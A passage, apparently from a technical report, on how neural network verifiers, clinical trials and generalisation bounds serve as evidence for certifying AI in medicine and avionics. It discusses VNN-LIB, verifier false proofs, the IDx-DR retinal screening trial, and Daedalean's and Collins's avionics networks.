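Alberti and colleagues argue that the field has concentrated too narrowly on robustness. They accept that this is partly because functional specifications for images and text are often impractical to write, but they also blame VNN-LIB, the standard language for giving properties to verifiers. Its first version was designed for local robustness and allows little more than ranges for the inputs and simple conditions on the outputs of a single network.

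In the contest, the best tool settled all but two of the functional queries, so the shortage seems to be of specifications rather than proving power. However, the networks in those queries take at most 402 inputs, and benchmark designers tend to choose problems that at least some tools can solve.

Researchers have worked around the limits of VNN-LIB by moving part of the specification into the network. The power-grid benchmark's network, for example, includes sines and cosines because VNN-LIB could not express them. Alberti and colleagues' CAISAR platform automates this. An engineer writes the property in a more expressive language, then CAISAR adds the necessary calculations to the network and passes the result to existing verifiers.

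CAISAR makes specifications easier to review by letting engineers write them in the original units. The ACAS Xu networks expect scaled inputs, so the files that verifiers read contain scaled numbers instead of feet and radians, and a mistake in the conversion would mean proving the wrong property. CAISAR includes the scaling in what the verifier checks, but the extra calculations slow the proof considerably. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, proved six of the ten properties in scaled form but only two in the original units.

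VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, removes many of the restrictions. It has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear arithmetic, several networks in one property, and several runs of the same network. An engineer can now write directly that a compressed network *g* must stay close to the original *f*:

for every *x* in the stated range: |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ δ

All the main-track benchmarks now have a version in the new language, and four other benchmarks exist only in that language. But a verifier may still be unable to prove a property written in it. When Alberti and colleagues used CAISAR to compare two networks with five inputs each, every verifier timed out.

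### Wrong verdicts

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the 2026 main track. Alpha-beta-CROWN received one, nnenum 58, NeuralSAT 94 and a new tool called Agate 955. These totals include both false proofs and counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. A late bug in Agate's counterexample output explains many of its penalties. False proofs are more dangerous than false counterexamples because they could lead engineers to put a faulty network into service, whereas engineers can detect a false counterexample by running the network on it.

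The contest detects a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If none does, the false proof earns 10 points. Under the 2025 and 2026 rules, one valid counterexample outweighs any number of claimed proofs, although Troxell and colleagues describe the organisers as settling disagreements by majority vote. Cross-checking is weakest on hard problems. In one benchmark on stable controllers, only alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 true properties, and Vibecheck uses some techniques from alpha-beta-CROWN.

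A correct verdict may not rest on a proof. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the outputs it finds satisfy it. Its developer describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The contest nevertheless credited it with 204 such verdicts, including 115 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, and penalised it only twice.

Problems with known answers are a better test. SoundnessBench consists of artificial queries, some with hidden counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN gave 14 correct proofs and 45 valid counterexamples on the benchmark's 60 queries, and received its only penalty. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. PyRAT received none but left 39 queries undecided, as a verifier should when it cannot find an answer.

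VeriStress-GT, the test suite by Troxell and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and uses networks that are robust by construction. One design arranges neurons in pairs with these inputs:

*z*₁ = γ + *w*·(*x* − *x*₀)
*z*₂ = γ − *w*·(*x* − *x*₀)

The inputs to the two neurons in each pair always add up to 2γ, so the larger is at least γ. The network takes the larger ReLU output from each pair, and the smallest of these values is the correct class's score. Every other class scores zero, so the correct class always wins if γ is positive. If γ is 0.1 and *w*·(*x* − *x*₀) ranges from −1 to 1, each neuron's input ranges from −0.9 to 1.1. A verifier that bounds the neurons separately then cannot rule out that both outputs are zero. PyRAT proved all 14 queries of this type, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 13, and nnenum proved none.

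Across all 225 queries, Marabou returned five false counterexamples, NeuralSAT returned two, and nnenum returned one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these to numerical tolerances. Some arose when the researchers set the radius to 99.9% of the largest value at which the network is robust.

The labels are less certain than the paper's title suggests. For 22 of the queries, the evidence of robustness is a numerical search from 50 random starting points that found no boundary inside the ball, which is a good test but not a proof.

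The suite cannot reveal a false proof either, because every query in it is meant to be robust. Troxell and colleagues found a false proof by testing on a separate set of networks that were not robust. To prove robustness with ten classes, a verifier must show that none of the nine wrong classes can win. One verifier checked these in turn but reported only the last result, so if the third class could win and the ninth could not, it declared the network robust. The developers have since corrected the bug. Troxell and colleagues did not name the tool, so readers cannot tell which earlier results the bug might affect.

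### Rounded arithmetic

Even a verifier without bugs may prove a property that the network lacks when it runs on a computer, because most verifiers treat the network as a formula over real numbers. A computer rounds after each step, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first and 1 if it subtracts first. A network that only slightly favors one class in exact arithmetic might therefore choose another on a particular processor. In a 2020 paper that Troxell and colleagues cite, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited such errors to find misclassified inputs for networks that a verifier had declared robust.

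Rounding may also explain some disagreements between tools. Alberti and colleagues found that the Python version of Marabou reported a counterexample to ACAS Xu property 10, which Marabou itself proved. The Python version warned of numerical problems during the run. CAISAR writes its specifications in double precision, but the ACAS Xu networks use single precision.

The 2026 contest introduced stricter rules for borderline cases. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the input condition exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found the counterexample still receives its 10 points, but it does not count against tools that reported a proof.

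Contradictory verdicts can therefore both earn points, and this happened at least once. On a benchmark of 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, alpha-beta-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and two other tools each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one query was counted as both proved and disproved. None of the three tools incurred a penalty, probably because of the tolerance rule.

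This compromise is reasonable for a contest, but an applicant for certification has to know which verdict applies to the product. One solution is to prove that the margin exceeds a bound on the rounding error, not just zero. The bound must hold for the processor and software that will run the network in service. PyRAT's developers say the tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but that covers only part of the problem if the aircraft's computer performs the operations in a different order.

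### Why certification depends on the verifier

DO-333, a companion to DO-178C, allows applicants to replace some testing with formal analysis if they justify the method's soundness and assumptions. SobolBox's verdicts would fail the soundness condition, and treating the network as a formula over real numbers is an assumption the applicant would have to justify. If the analysis covers a model or source code, the applicant must also show that the result holds for the program that runs on the aircraft.

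DO-330 covers tool qualification, which an applicant needs when a tool replaces or automates a required activity and nobody checks the tool's output. It has five qualification levels, and level 1 is the most demanding. A code generator for software at assurance level A needs level 1 because its errors can directly enter the aircraft's software. A verifier can miss an error but cannot introduce one, so level 5 is normally enough. It needs level 4 for software at assurance levels A and B if the applicant also uses its results to justify omitting other activities. Neural network verifiers could easily fall into this category, since applicants may want proofs to compensate for the traceability and structural coverage that a network cannot provide.

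At level 5, the applicant mainly has to define what the tool must do in its intended use and show that it does it. Level 4 requires more evidence about the tool's own requirements and development. SoundnessBench and VeriStress-GT could supply some of the test cases. A good contest result is weaker evidence, because research tools change from year to year and teams can tune their settings for each benchmark.

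### Proofs that another program can check

A different solution is to make the verifier's output checkable, so that nobody has to trust the verifier. Counterexamples are already checkable. For proofs, the verifier would have to produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a smaller, independent program can check.

A certificate that the two-neuron network from the branch-and-bound example is robust at a radius of 0.4 needs only two cases. The margin is at least 0.2 if the second neuron is active and at least 0.7 if it is inactive. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and repeats the arithmetic. Neither check depends on how the verifier chose the cases or computed its bounds, which is where most of the complicated code is.

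This would also simplify qualification. DO-178C requires qualification only for tools whose output nobody checks, so the applicant could qualify the checker instead of the verifier. Vibecheck, for example, incurred no penalties in 2026, but an AI system wrote it in two months, and an applicant might struggle to provide level 4 evidence about its development. Its origin would matter much less if the checker were qualified.

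The Marabou and NeuralSAT teams have both published methods for producing such proofs, NeuralSAT's in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2026). The contest does not yet require them, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Length is one obstacle, because the number of cases can grow exponentially. The checker also needs exact arithmetic or reliable bounds on its own rounding errors. Even a perfect proof covers only the formula it describes, so the applicant still has to show that the aircraft's computer calculates that formula closely enough.

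## Screening for eye disease: approval on measured performance

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor looking at them, whether a patient should see an eye specialist. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. The maker had run a clinical trial with targets fixed in advance, but had no formal specification of a diseased retina and no proof of robustness.

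Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. More than 24,000 people in the United States lose vision from it each year. Treatment works best when it starts early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. IDx-DR lets general practices do the screening.

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the system to adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. These limits function as an operational design domain. Staff take two photographs of each eye, and one algorithm checks their quality. Several detectors, most of them neural networks, then each search for one kind of damage, such as bleeding, and another trained algorithm combines their findings. A reviewer can follow this structure, but no written rule defines what bleeding looks like in pixels.

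### The trial

The trial measured sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the system clears. Patients counted as having the disease if they had retinopathy that was worse than mild or swelling at the centre of the retina. The targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 patients at ten general practices. An outside company locked the software and kept its maker away from it until the trial ended. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

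To establish the correct diagnosis, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional images of each patient's eyes and a scan of retinal thickness. Three expert readers graded the photographs by majority vote. The readers had information that IDx-DR never received, so this is a stronger check than labelling the network's own input images, as is usual for traffic signs.

Of the 900 patients, 852 completed the trial and had a usable expert grading:

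| Experts' finding | "Detected" | "Not detected" | Unreadable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 173 | 25 | 10 | 208 |
| No disease | 65 | 556 | 23 | 644 |

With unreadable cases excluded, sensitivity was 87.4% (173/198) and specificity was 89.5% (556/621). Partway through, the trial began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases of eye disease. The main analysis corrected specificity for this and gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

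Both figures beat their targets, but the formal test was only whether the true values exceeded 75% and 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the results rule out a true sensitivity of 75% but not one of 83%.

### Patients without a result

A system can improve its score by rejecting difficult images, as the guard on TaxiNet did. IDx-DR allowed three attempts, then three more after eye drops to widen the pupils, and still gave no result for 33 of the 852 patients.

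Ten of the 33 had the disease. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to 173/208, or 83.2%, below the target. Under the labelling, however, staff should retest such patients or refer them to a specialist. If all 33 count as referrals, sensitivity is 88.0% and specificity 86.3%, and both meet their targets. The second calculation is closer to what should happen in a clinic if staff follow the instructions.

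Another 40 patients had no usable expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7% and its specificity 89.8%, still above the formal test's thresholds of 75% and 77.5%.

Nearly half of the 73 patients left out of the main analysis had cloudy lenses or lenses that the experts could not grade, compared with a tenth of those included. The reported accuracy in the main analysis therefore applies to patients whose eyes were easier to photograph. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference in race, but their figures show that 47% of those left out were Black, compared with 28% of those included, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

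### In what sense the endpoints were the specification

The two targets, or endpoints, can be written as requirements:

Pr(output is "detected" | patient has the disease) ≥ 0.85

Pr(output is "not detected" | patient does not have it) ≥ 0.825

Like any specification, these requirements were set before the test, and the product could have failed them. But a formal specification must hold for every input, whereas these requirements concern an average over a population. No single wrong answer violates them, and neither did the 25 missed patients.

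Suppose 5% of patients with the disease have an unusual form that the system always misses, and it detects 92% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 92%, or 87.4%, the same as in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant differences in sensitivity by age, sex, race or several other factors. Such an analysis can examine a group only if researchers recorded who belongs to it and it includes enough of the 198 patients.

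The FDA accepted a miss rate of about 13% because of the consequences of each kind of error. A false alarm sends a patient to an eye examination that guidelines recommend every year anyway. A miss delays treatment, but the disease usually progresses slowly, and the next screening may still find it. Ophthalmologists who examine patients directly also miss cases. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, their average sensitivities were 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard.

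In a smaller study in the decision summary, three operators using two cameras examined 24 patients ten times each, and for 23 of them the readable results never changed. This study is the closest thing in the file to a robustness test, and it uses real variation between photographs rather than perturbations bounded by a norm and a radius. It also suggests that errors are not independent from one screening to the next. If they were, only 1.6% of patients with the disease would be missed twice. Instead, the system will probably miss the same eye again if the disease has not progressed. The FDA's argument therefore depends on the disease becoming easier to detect as it gets worse. The trial supports this, since IDx-DR flagged every patient above a moderate grade of retinopathy.

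The authorisation created a new class of device, with conditions that later products must also meet. The regulation, published in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, requires clinical measurements of sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, and of how much results vary with the user and the camera. It also requires a hazard analysis, but it sets no minimum accuracy and does not require a proof of robustness. IDx-DR's file also contained conventional software requirements and traceability documents. The maker could use conventional evidence for the software as a whole and the trial for what the networks had learned.

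### The 3/*n* rule

How far this approach can extend to other industries depends on how rare failures have to be. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and passes *n* independent trials without a failure. The chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small

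About 300 cases without a failure support the claim that a system fails in at most one case in a hundred. A clinic could collect that many cases in months. IDx-DR's targets allowed many failures, so the trial's planners needed only 149 patients with the disease and 682 without it.

The usual aviation limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one aircraft or 342 years for a thousand flying continuously. A single failure in *n* hours of testing raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Strictly, any change to the network means restarting the test.

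Aviation approves conventional software based on its development process rather than its measured performance, but neural networks do not fit that process. An aircraft maker therefore cannot simply copy the medical approach for its most critical functions. It could suit functions with milder consequences, where a failure rate of one in a hundred or one in a thousand is tolerable.

### When use differs from the test

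All this arithmetic assumes, as generalisation bounds normally do, that conditions in use resemble those in the test.

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the clinical trial. Part of the drop probably came from photographs taken by newly trained staff and from a less selected group of patients. But the trial also used a stricter reference standard, because its experts could see swelling that does not show in flat photographs. The comparison is a good reason to test in clinics, but it does not show how much of the drop came from the changed conditions.

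Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the chance that a result is correct depends on how common the disease is in the population. In the trial, about 24% of the analysed patients had the disease, and 73% of positive results were correct. In a population where 10% have it, only about 48% of positive results would be correct.

A new camera can change the input much more than the small perturbations in robustness benchmarks do. The maker ran a separate preregistered study at eight practices in 2023 for a handheld camera with lower contrast and a narrower view of the retina, rather than assume that the earlier results would carry over. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study.

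There is much less evidence about adversarial images. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that using separate detectors for each kind of damage makes the system more robust to small perturbations, because the detectors partly overlap. They cite earlier work on adversarial retinal images, but the trial did not test the claim. Deliberate attacks may matter less in a clinic that takes its own photographs than for road signs, which anyone can alter, but a trial that uses only ordinary photographs cannot show how the system would respond to them.

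Complaints after approval do not fill the gap either. The manufacturer reports that the system is used in more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review. FDA's *TPLC* database of device records lists only one adverse-event report for the whole class. That report, from 2025, concerns glaucoma and raised eye pressure, which IDx-DR does not screen for, according to its labelling. Missed cases of retinopathy are seldom noticed, so few reports would be expected even if the system missed many patients.

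### A proposal for statistical certificates

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose extending approval based on measured performance to high-risk AI in general. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability δ and a range of input changes ε. The developer would then use two existing sampling tools, which need no access to the model's weights, to show that the failure rate stays below δ.

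The first tool, RoMA, examines one input at a time:

1. It generates random altered copies of the input within ε.
2. It runs the network on each copy and records the highest confidence given to any wrong class.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and transforms them if they do not.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong class would cross a chosen confidence threshold.

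The second, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of correctly classified inputs in one category and averages the results. It then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The result is a probability of failure, not a certified radius as in randomised smoothing.

Levy and Perl report an earlier comparison in which RoMA's estimates for ACAS Xu networks differed from exact calculations by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. Their own case study is an emergency-braking camera that must detect pedestrians despite glare, scratches and sensor noise, with δ set at one in a billion per hour. They set out the procedure but report no measured failure rate, so the case study does not show that any real system could pass.

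The arithmetic suggests that none could pass at that level. For a margin *t* at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

*n* = ln(100)/(2*t*²)

inputs. If *t* is one in a billion, *n* is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Processing a million images a second would take some 73,000 years, and that leaves out the altered copies of each image. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and say that developers can calculate *n* in advance, but they do not give the number.

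The fitted curve does not solve this problem. On a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the mean, and a few thousand samples cannot show whether the curve is still accurate there. Levy and Perl accept that sampling may miss a narrow region of failures, and that the certificate no longer holds if the scores are not normal or if conditions leave the tested range. The certificate also starts from correctly classified inputs, so a detector that misses 13% of pedestrians in ordinary images could receive a good certificate based on the other 87%.

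The first stage of the proposal is more persuasive than the second. Levy and Perl argue that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk as a number, and that someone with public authority should have to choose one. This nearly happened for IDx-DR, whose trial designers discussed the performance targets with the FDA beforehand. Sampling can verify failure rates at the level the FDA accepted in that trial.

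### Changing an approved model

A trial measures one version of a system, so its evidence may not apply after the network is retrained. IDx-DR's original submission included a protocol stating how large a change would require a new one.

In August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on a broader arrangement, the predetermined change control plan. According to *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and validate them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan as part of the original application, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still need a new submission.

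Separate FDA draft guidance from January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, writes that developers are expected to validate performance across representative populations and monitor it for drift after release. This is robustness in a clinical sense, meaning accuracy that holds across patient groups and over time. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a priority for the coming year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. For devices that use generative AI, the agency had published only a discussion paper asking for comments (FDA, 2026). Even final guidance is not legally binding, unlike the regulation on retinal devices.

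A 2022 update to IDx-DR shows how much depends on what the manufacturer measures again. The company replaced the algorithm that checks image quality and tested the new version on stored photographs from the original trial, as Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records:

| | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without a result, out of 850 | 31 | 41 |
| Sensitivity, leaving those patients out | 87.4% | 87.7% |
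| Sensitivity, counting them as errors | 85.2% | 84.2% |

The new version scored slightly better on one measure and slightly worse on the other, with both differences well within the margin of error. The FDA cleared it as substantially equivalent. The stored photographs also can't show which pictures operators would have kept with the new algorithm, because in the trial they retook pictures until the old one accepted them or they ran out of attempts.

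## Two avionics networks put forward for approval

IDx-DR's maker could rely on a clinical trial because its system was allowed to miss about one patient in eight. Aviation regulators have been working out what evidence to accept in place of such a trial, mainly through two projects. Daedalean, a Zurich company founded in 2016, has developed a camera system that looks for other aircraft. Collins Aerospace has trained a small network to recommend a cruising altitude. Neither network steers the aircraft, and the pilot decides what to do with its output. An existing algorithm calculates the altitude that Collins's network should recommend, but no algorithm defines what other aircraft, such as a distant glider, look like to Daedalean's camera.

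### A camera that looks for traffic

Daedalean developed PilotEye, its detector for use on fixed-wing aircraft, with the US avionics maker Avidyne. The helicopter version is called Ailumina Vista. Daedalean wants to certify both at assurance level C, according to AIN (2025). Existing collision-avoidance equipment relies on signals from other aircraft, while a camera can also find gliders, balloons and birds that transmit nothing.

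EASA and Daedalean studied how to assure such systems in two joint projects. The 2020 report used a landing-guidance camera as its example and introduced the W-shaped development process, which adds steps for data and training to the conventional sequence. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, an updated version of the 2021 report, turned to traffic detection. Their example system works as follows:

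1. A camera takes a 12-megapixel picture.
2. Conventional software masks any parts of the aircraft itself, adjusts the colour values and cuts the picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels.
3. A neural network draws a box around each flying object in a tile and gives a confidence for each category, such as fixed-wing aircraft or drone.
4. A conventional tracking program links boxes from successive pictures and reports an object only once it has confirmed the track.

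Only the third step is learned, so engineers can develop the rest in the usual way. The tracker also corrects some of the network's errors by dropping false detections that do not recur and filling in brief gaps. The network can detect an object without identifying its category. If it gives 45% to "fixed-wing", 45% to "rotorcraft" and 10% to "no object", the category is unclear, but the total probability given to an object being there is 90%.

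### What replaced the functional specification

A functional specification would define which arrangements of pixels show an aircraft. The joint reports use four linked kinds of evidence instead. The developer states the operating conditions, collects data that represent them, bounds how far the error in operation can exceed the error in testing, and monitors for inputs unlike the collected data.

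Cima and colleagues give the operational design domain for the traffic detector in physical terms:

| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear enough for visual flight |
| Time of day | From 1 hour after sunrise to 1 hour before sunset |
| Minimum height | 300 feet above the ground |
| Maximum height | At least 15,000 feet above the ground and 25,000 feet above sea level |
| Pitch | 30 degrees up or down |
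| Roll | 60 degrees either way |
| Field of view | 66 degrees vertically, 220 degrees horizontally |
| Closest object | 10 metres |

An assessor can review these limits and ask for data from every part of the range. The data requirements must specify details that the limits do not, such as how many pictures of gliders against snow and how many models of glider the data should contain. A separate verification step checks whether the data are complete and representative.

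Collecting such data is laborious. Daedalean put cameras in a glider and entered it in a gliding competition, then did the same at a balloon competition, according to AIN's *Daedalean's AI and Sensor Tech Set to Boost Aircraft Situational Awareness* (2025). Daedalean's head of engineering, Sylvain Alarie, told Aerospace Testing International that developers can paste pictures of real aircraft into other scenes for training, but that they ultimately need real data. They also have to show regulators that the training and verification data are independent.

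### Bounding the error on new inputs

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can perform on new inputs than on the data used to measure it. The simplest version applies to a finished network tested on *m* independent examples that played no part in training:

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*m*))

The true error is the average error over all inputs from the same source as the test examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl also use for their proposed certificates. If a detector misses the aircraft in 2% of 10,000 test images and δ is 1%, the added margin is 1.5 percentage points, so the true miss rate is at most 3.5% with 99% confidence.

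Cima and colleagues warn that comparing several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers control the comparison carefully. A developer who tests 100 networks on the same images and keeps the best must replace ln(1/δ) with ln(100/δ), which raises the margin to 2.1 points.

Images from the same encounter are not independent, which is a more serious problem. If the 10,000 images came from 100 encounters, and the detector found the aircraft in either all or none of the images from each encounter, the effective sample size would be 100 and the margin would be 15 points.

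Bounds based on the training data are much looser. Training picks the network that suits the data, so the bound has to allow for every network that training could have picked. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes the standard solution, which is to bound the worst gap among all the candidates. With *N* candidates, this gives:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / (2*m*))

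A network with a million 8-bit weights has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln *N* is about 5.5 million. With 100,000 independent training images, the margin is about 530 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take about 12 billion images. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, says in *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, that the company's networks have millions of adjustable parameters.

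Theorists have replaced the simple count of candidates with subtler measures of a network's flexibility, such as the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. Jiang (2019), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks*, notes that these classical theories still suggest that very large networks should do badly on new data, although in practice they often do well. A network with a loose bound may therefore still perform well, but the bound gives an assessor nothing to rely on. Bagnall and Stewart, in *Certifying the True Error*, proved generalisation bounds in the proof-checking program Coq, which guards against mistakes in the derivation but does not make a loose bound tighter.

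The test-set bound is more useful, but it still assumes that flights in service resemble the test flights. SERC (2020), a US systems engineering research centre, presents a bound that allows for a difference:

error in operation ≤ error in the original conditions + *d* + *C*

Here *d* measures the distance between the two sets of conditions, and *C* depends on factors such as the complexity of the model. Daedalean calls such differences "domain gaps" and argues in Future Transport-News' *Explainable AI* (2022) that developers should measure them and demonstrate generalisation, rather than try to explain a network well enough to apply DO-178C to it.

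This identifies the difficulty but does not remove it. If 5% of the pictures taken in service show a kind of haze missing from the test data, and the detector might fail on all of them, the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 3.5% to about 8.3%. The test data cannot supply the 5% figure, so someone has to find out how often that haze occurs where the aircraft will fly.

### Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs

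Cima and colleagues consider it essential to check during operation that inputs still match the distribution identified in development, because the performance guarantee depends on that match. Ordinary instruments can do part of this check. The example system receives the aircraft's height above the ground and suppresses its output below a set height. A clock and an attitude sensor could check the limits on time of day, pitch and roll.

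The monitor can detect haze or an unfamiliar background only from the image, so it needs a statistical test of whether the image resembles the training data. Such tests can reject correct detections, as SMIRK's familiarity check did. A similar check in a traffic detector might reject a correct detection of an unusual aircraft.

A network can also misidentify an object because it looks familiar. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a network in the second joint report that identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The network's training images included the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. A familiarity check might well accept the cone, since the network had learned to associate that shape with helicopters. Explanation methods, which trace an answer back to parts of the image, can reveal this kind of error.

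Another option is to check the network's output against other sensors. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) adds monitors based on satellite positioning, inertial sensors and conventional computer vision to a taxiing network, and a separate program can slow or stop the aircraft. This works because several instruments can measure the aircraft's position. A camera-only detector has no second measurement to compare with if a glider transmits nothing. Cima and colleagues suggest showing the pilot a small picture of each detected object, which lets the pilot dismiss false detections but doesn't reveal aircraft the detector missed.

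### PilotEye's certification date

Daedalean (2022) announced that PilotEye would launch in 2023 and that the certification application had already been submitted. *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023) reported in May that Avidyne still hoped for approval that year. The expected date then moved to the end of 2024 or early 2025, according to *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* (Warwick). In August 2025, Gouverneur gave the end of that year as the target in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025).

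The project must pass four audits, which EASA and the FAA attend together. Alarie explained that the first examines the plans and the second the requirements and design. By the third, Daedalean must have completed about 75% of the verification of the hardware, software and model. The fourth confirms that everything is finished. The company had passed two by mid-2025, and AOPA reports that the third was due to begin that summer.

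The end of 2025 passed without an announcement. As of December 2026, there was no public report of either regulator certifying PilotEye or Ailumina Vista, and no new public target date. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes demonstrations and proposed rules at an EASA conference in September but no certified neural network.

Destinus, a European missile and drone developer, has since bought Daedalean in a deal worth 180 million Swiss francs, according to ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026). Destinus says that the civil work will continue. Even before the sale was complete, Alarie said that the first customer was military and that civil manufacturers were interested but waiting, because they feared that EASA might block the project after they had committed to it. No public evidence shows whether technical problems, the regulators' workload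 or the company's priorities caused the latest delay.

### The cruise-level adviser

Collins chose an easier function, a Recommended Cruise Level adviser that suggests the best altitude for a flight. A conventional algorithm can calculate this but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins trained a compact network to do the same job. Because the pilot can ignore the advice and a bad suggestion has minor consequences, the function has assurance level D.

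Kyle Ford of Collins says in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) that the aim of the network was to test the certification path, and that this took more than a year of work with the FAA. The network gave pilots no new capability, and its low level let Collins and the FAA concentrate on the new kinds of evidence without putting flights at much risk.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the white paper that Collins submitted covered the network's design, intended use and operational design domain, the origin and preparation of the training data, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings. It also contained test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

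The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle a novel certification question for a particular project. The issue paper applies to this network under several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not relax the assurance requirements just because the network was one part of a larger program.

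An approved issue paper establishes what evidence the FAA will accept as a means of compliance. Collins still has to produce that evidence for a specific piece of equipment, the FAA has to find that the equipment complies, and the finished unit then needs approval for installation in an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the project demonstrated that novel machine-learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes, since they describe only an agreed method, not an approved unit. One of the three, Cofer, works for Collins.

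Daedalean's joint reports with EASA have even less legal force. Cima and colleagues' report carries a disclaimer that it creates no expectation of future approval.

### How a reference algorithm changes the evidence

Ford argues that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it uses a neural network or conventional software. This is convincing for the cruise-level adviser because engineers can state the right behaviour. If *g* is the original algorithm and *f* the network, a natural requirement is:

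for every *x* in the operational design domain: |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ δ

This resembles the comparison between the ACAS Xu networks and their lookup table. Engineers can run the algorithm on the ground at any input they choose, so they can produce as many correct answers as computing time allows. Even the looser kind of generalisation bound can then be useful: for a network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, 10 million randomly chosen examples give a margin of 1.7 percentage points. Daedalean, by contrast, has to fly to collect real images, which people then have to label.

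Robustness also means different things in the two projects. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for a network's sensitivity, meaning how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. For the cruise-level adviser, engineers can compare the network's sensitivity with the algorithm's. Suppose the aircraft's weight is one of the inputs, and the algorithm recommends 37,000 feet at 59,700 kilograms and 35,000 feet at 60,300. A network that makes the same 2,000-foot change is correct, but it would fail a simple robustness test that allowed a change of only 1,000 feet.

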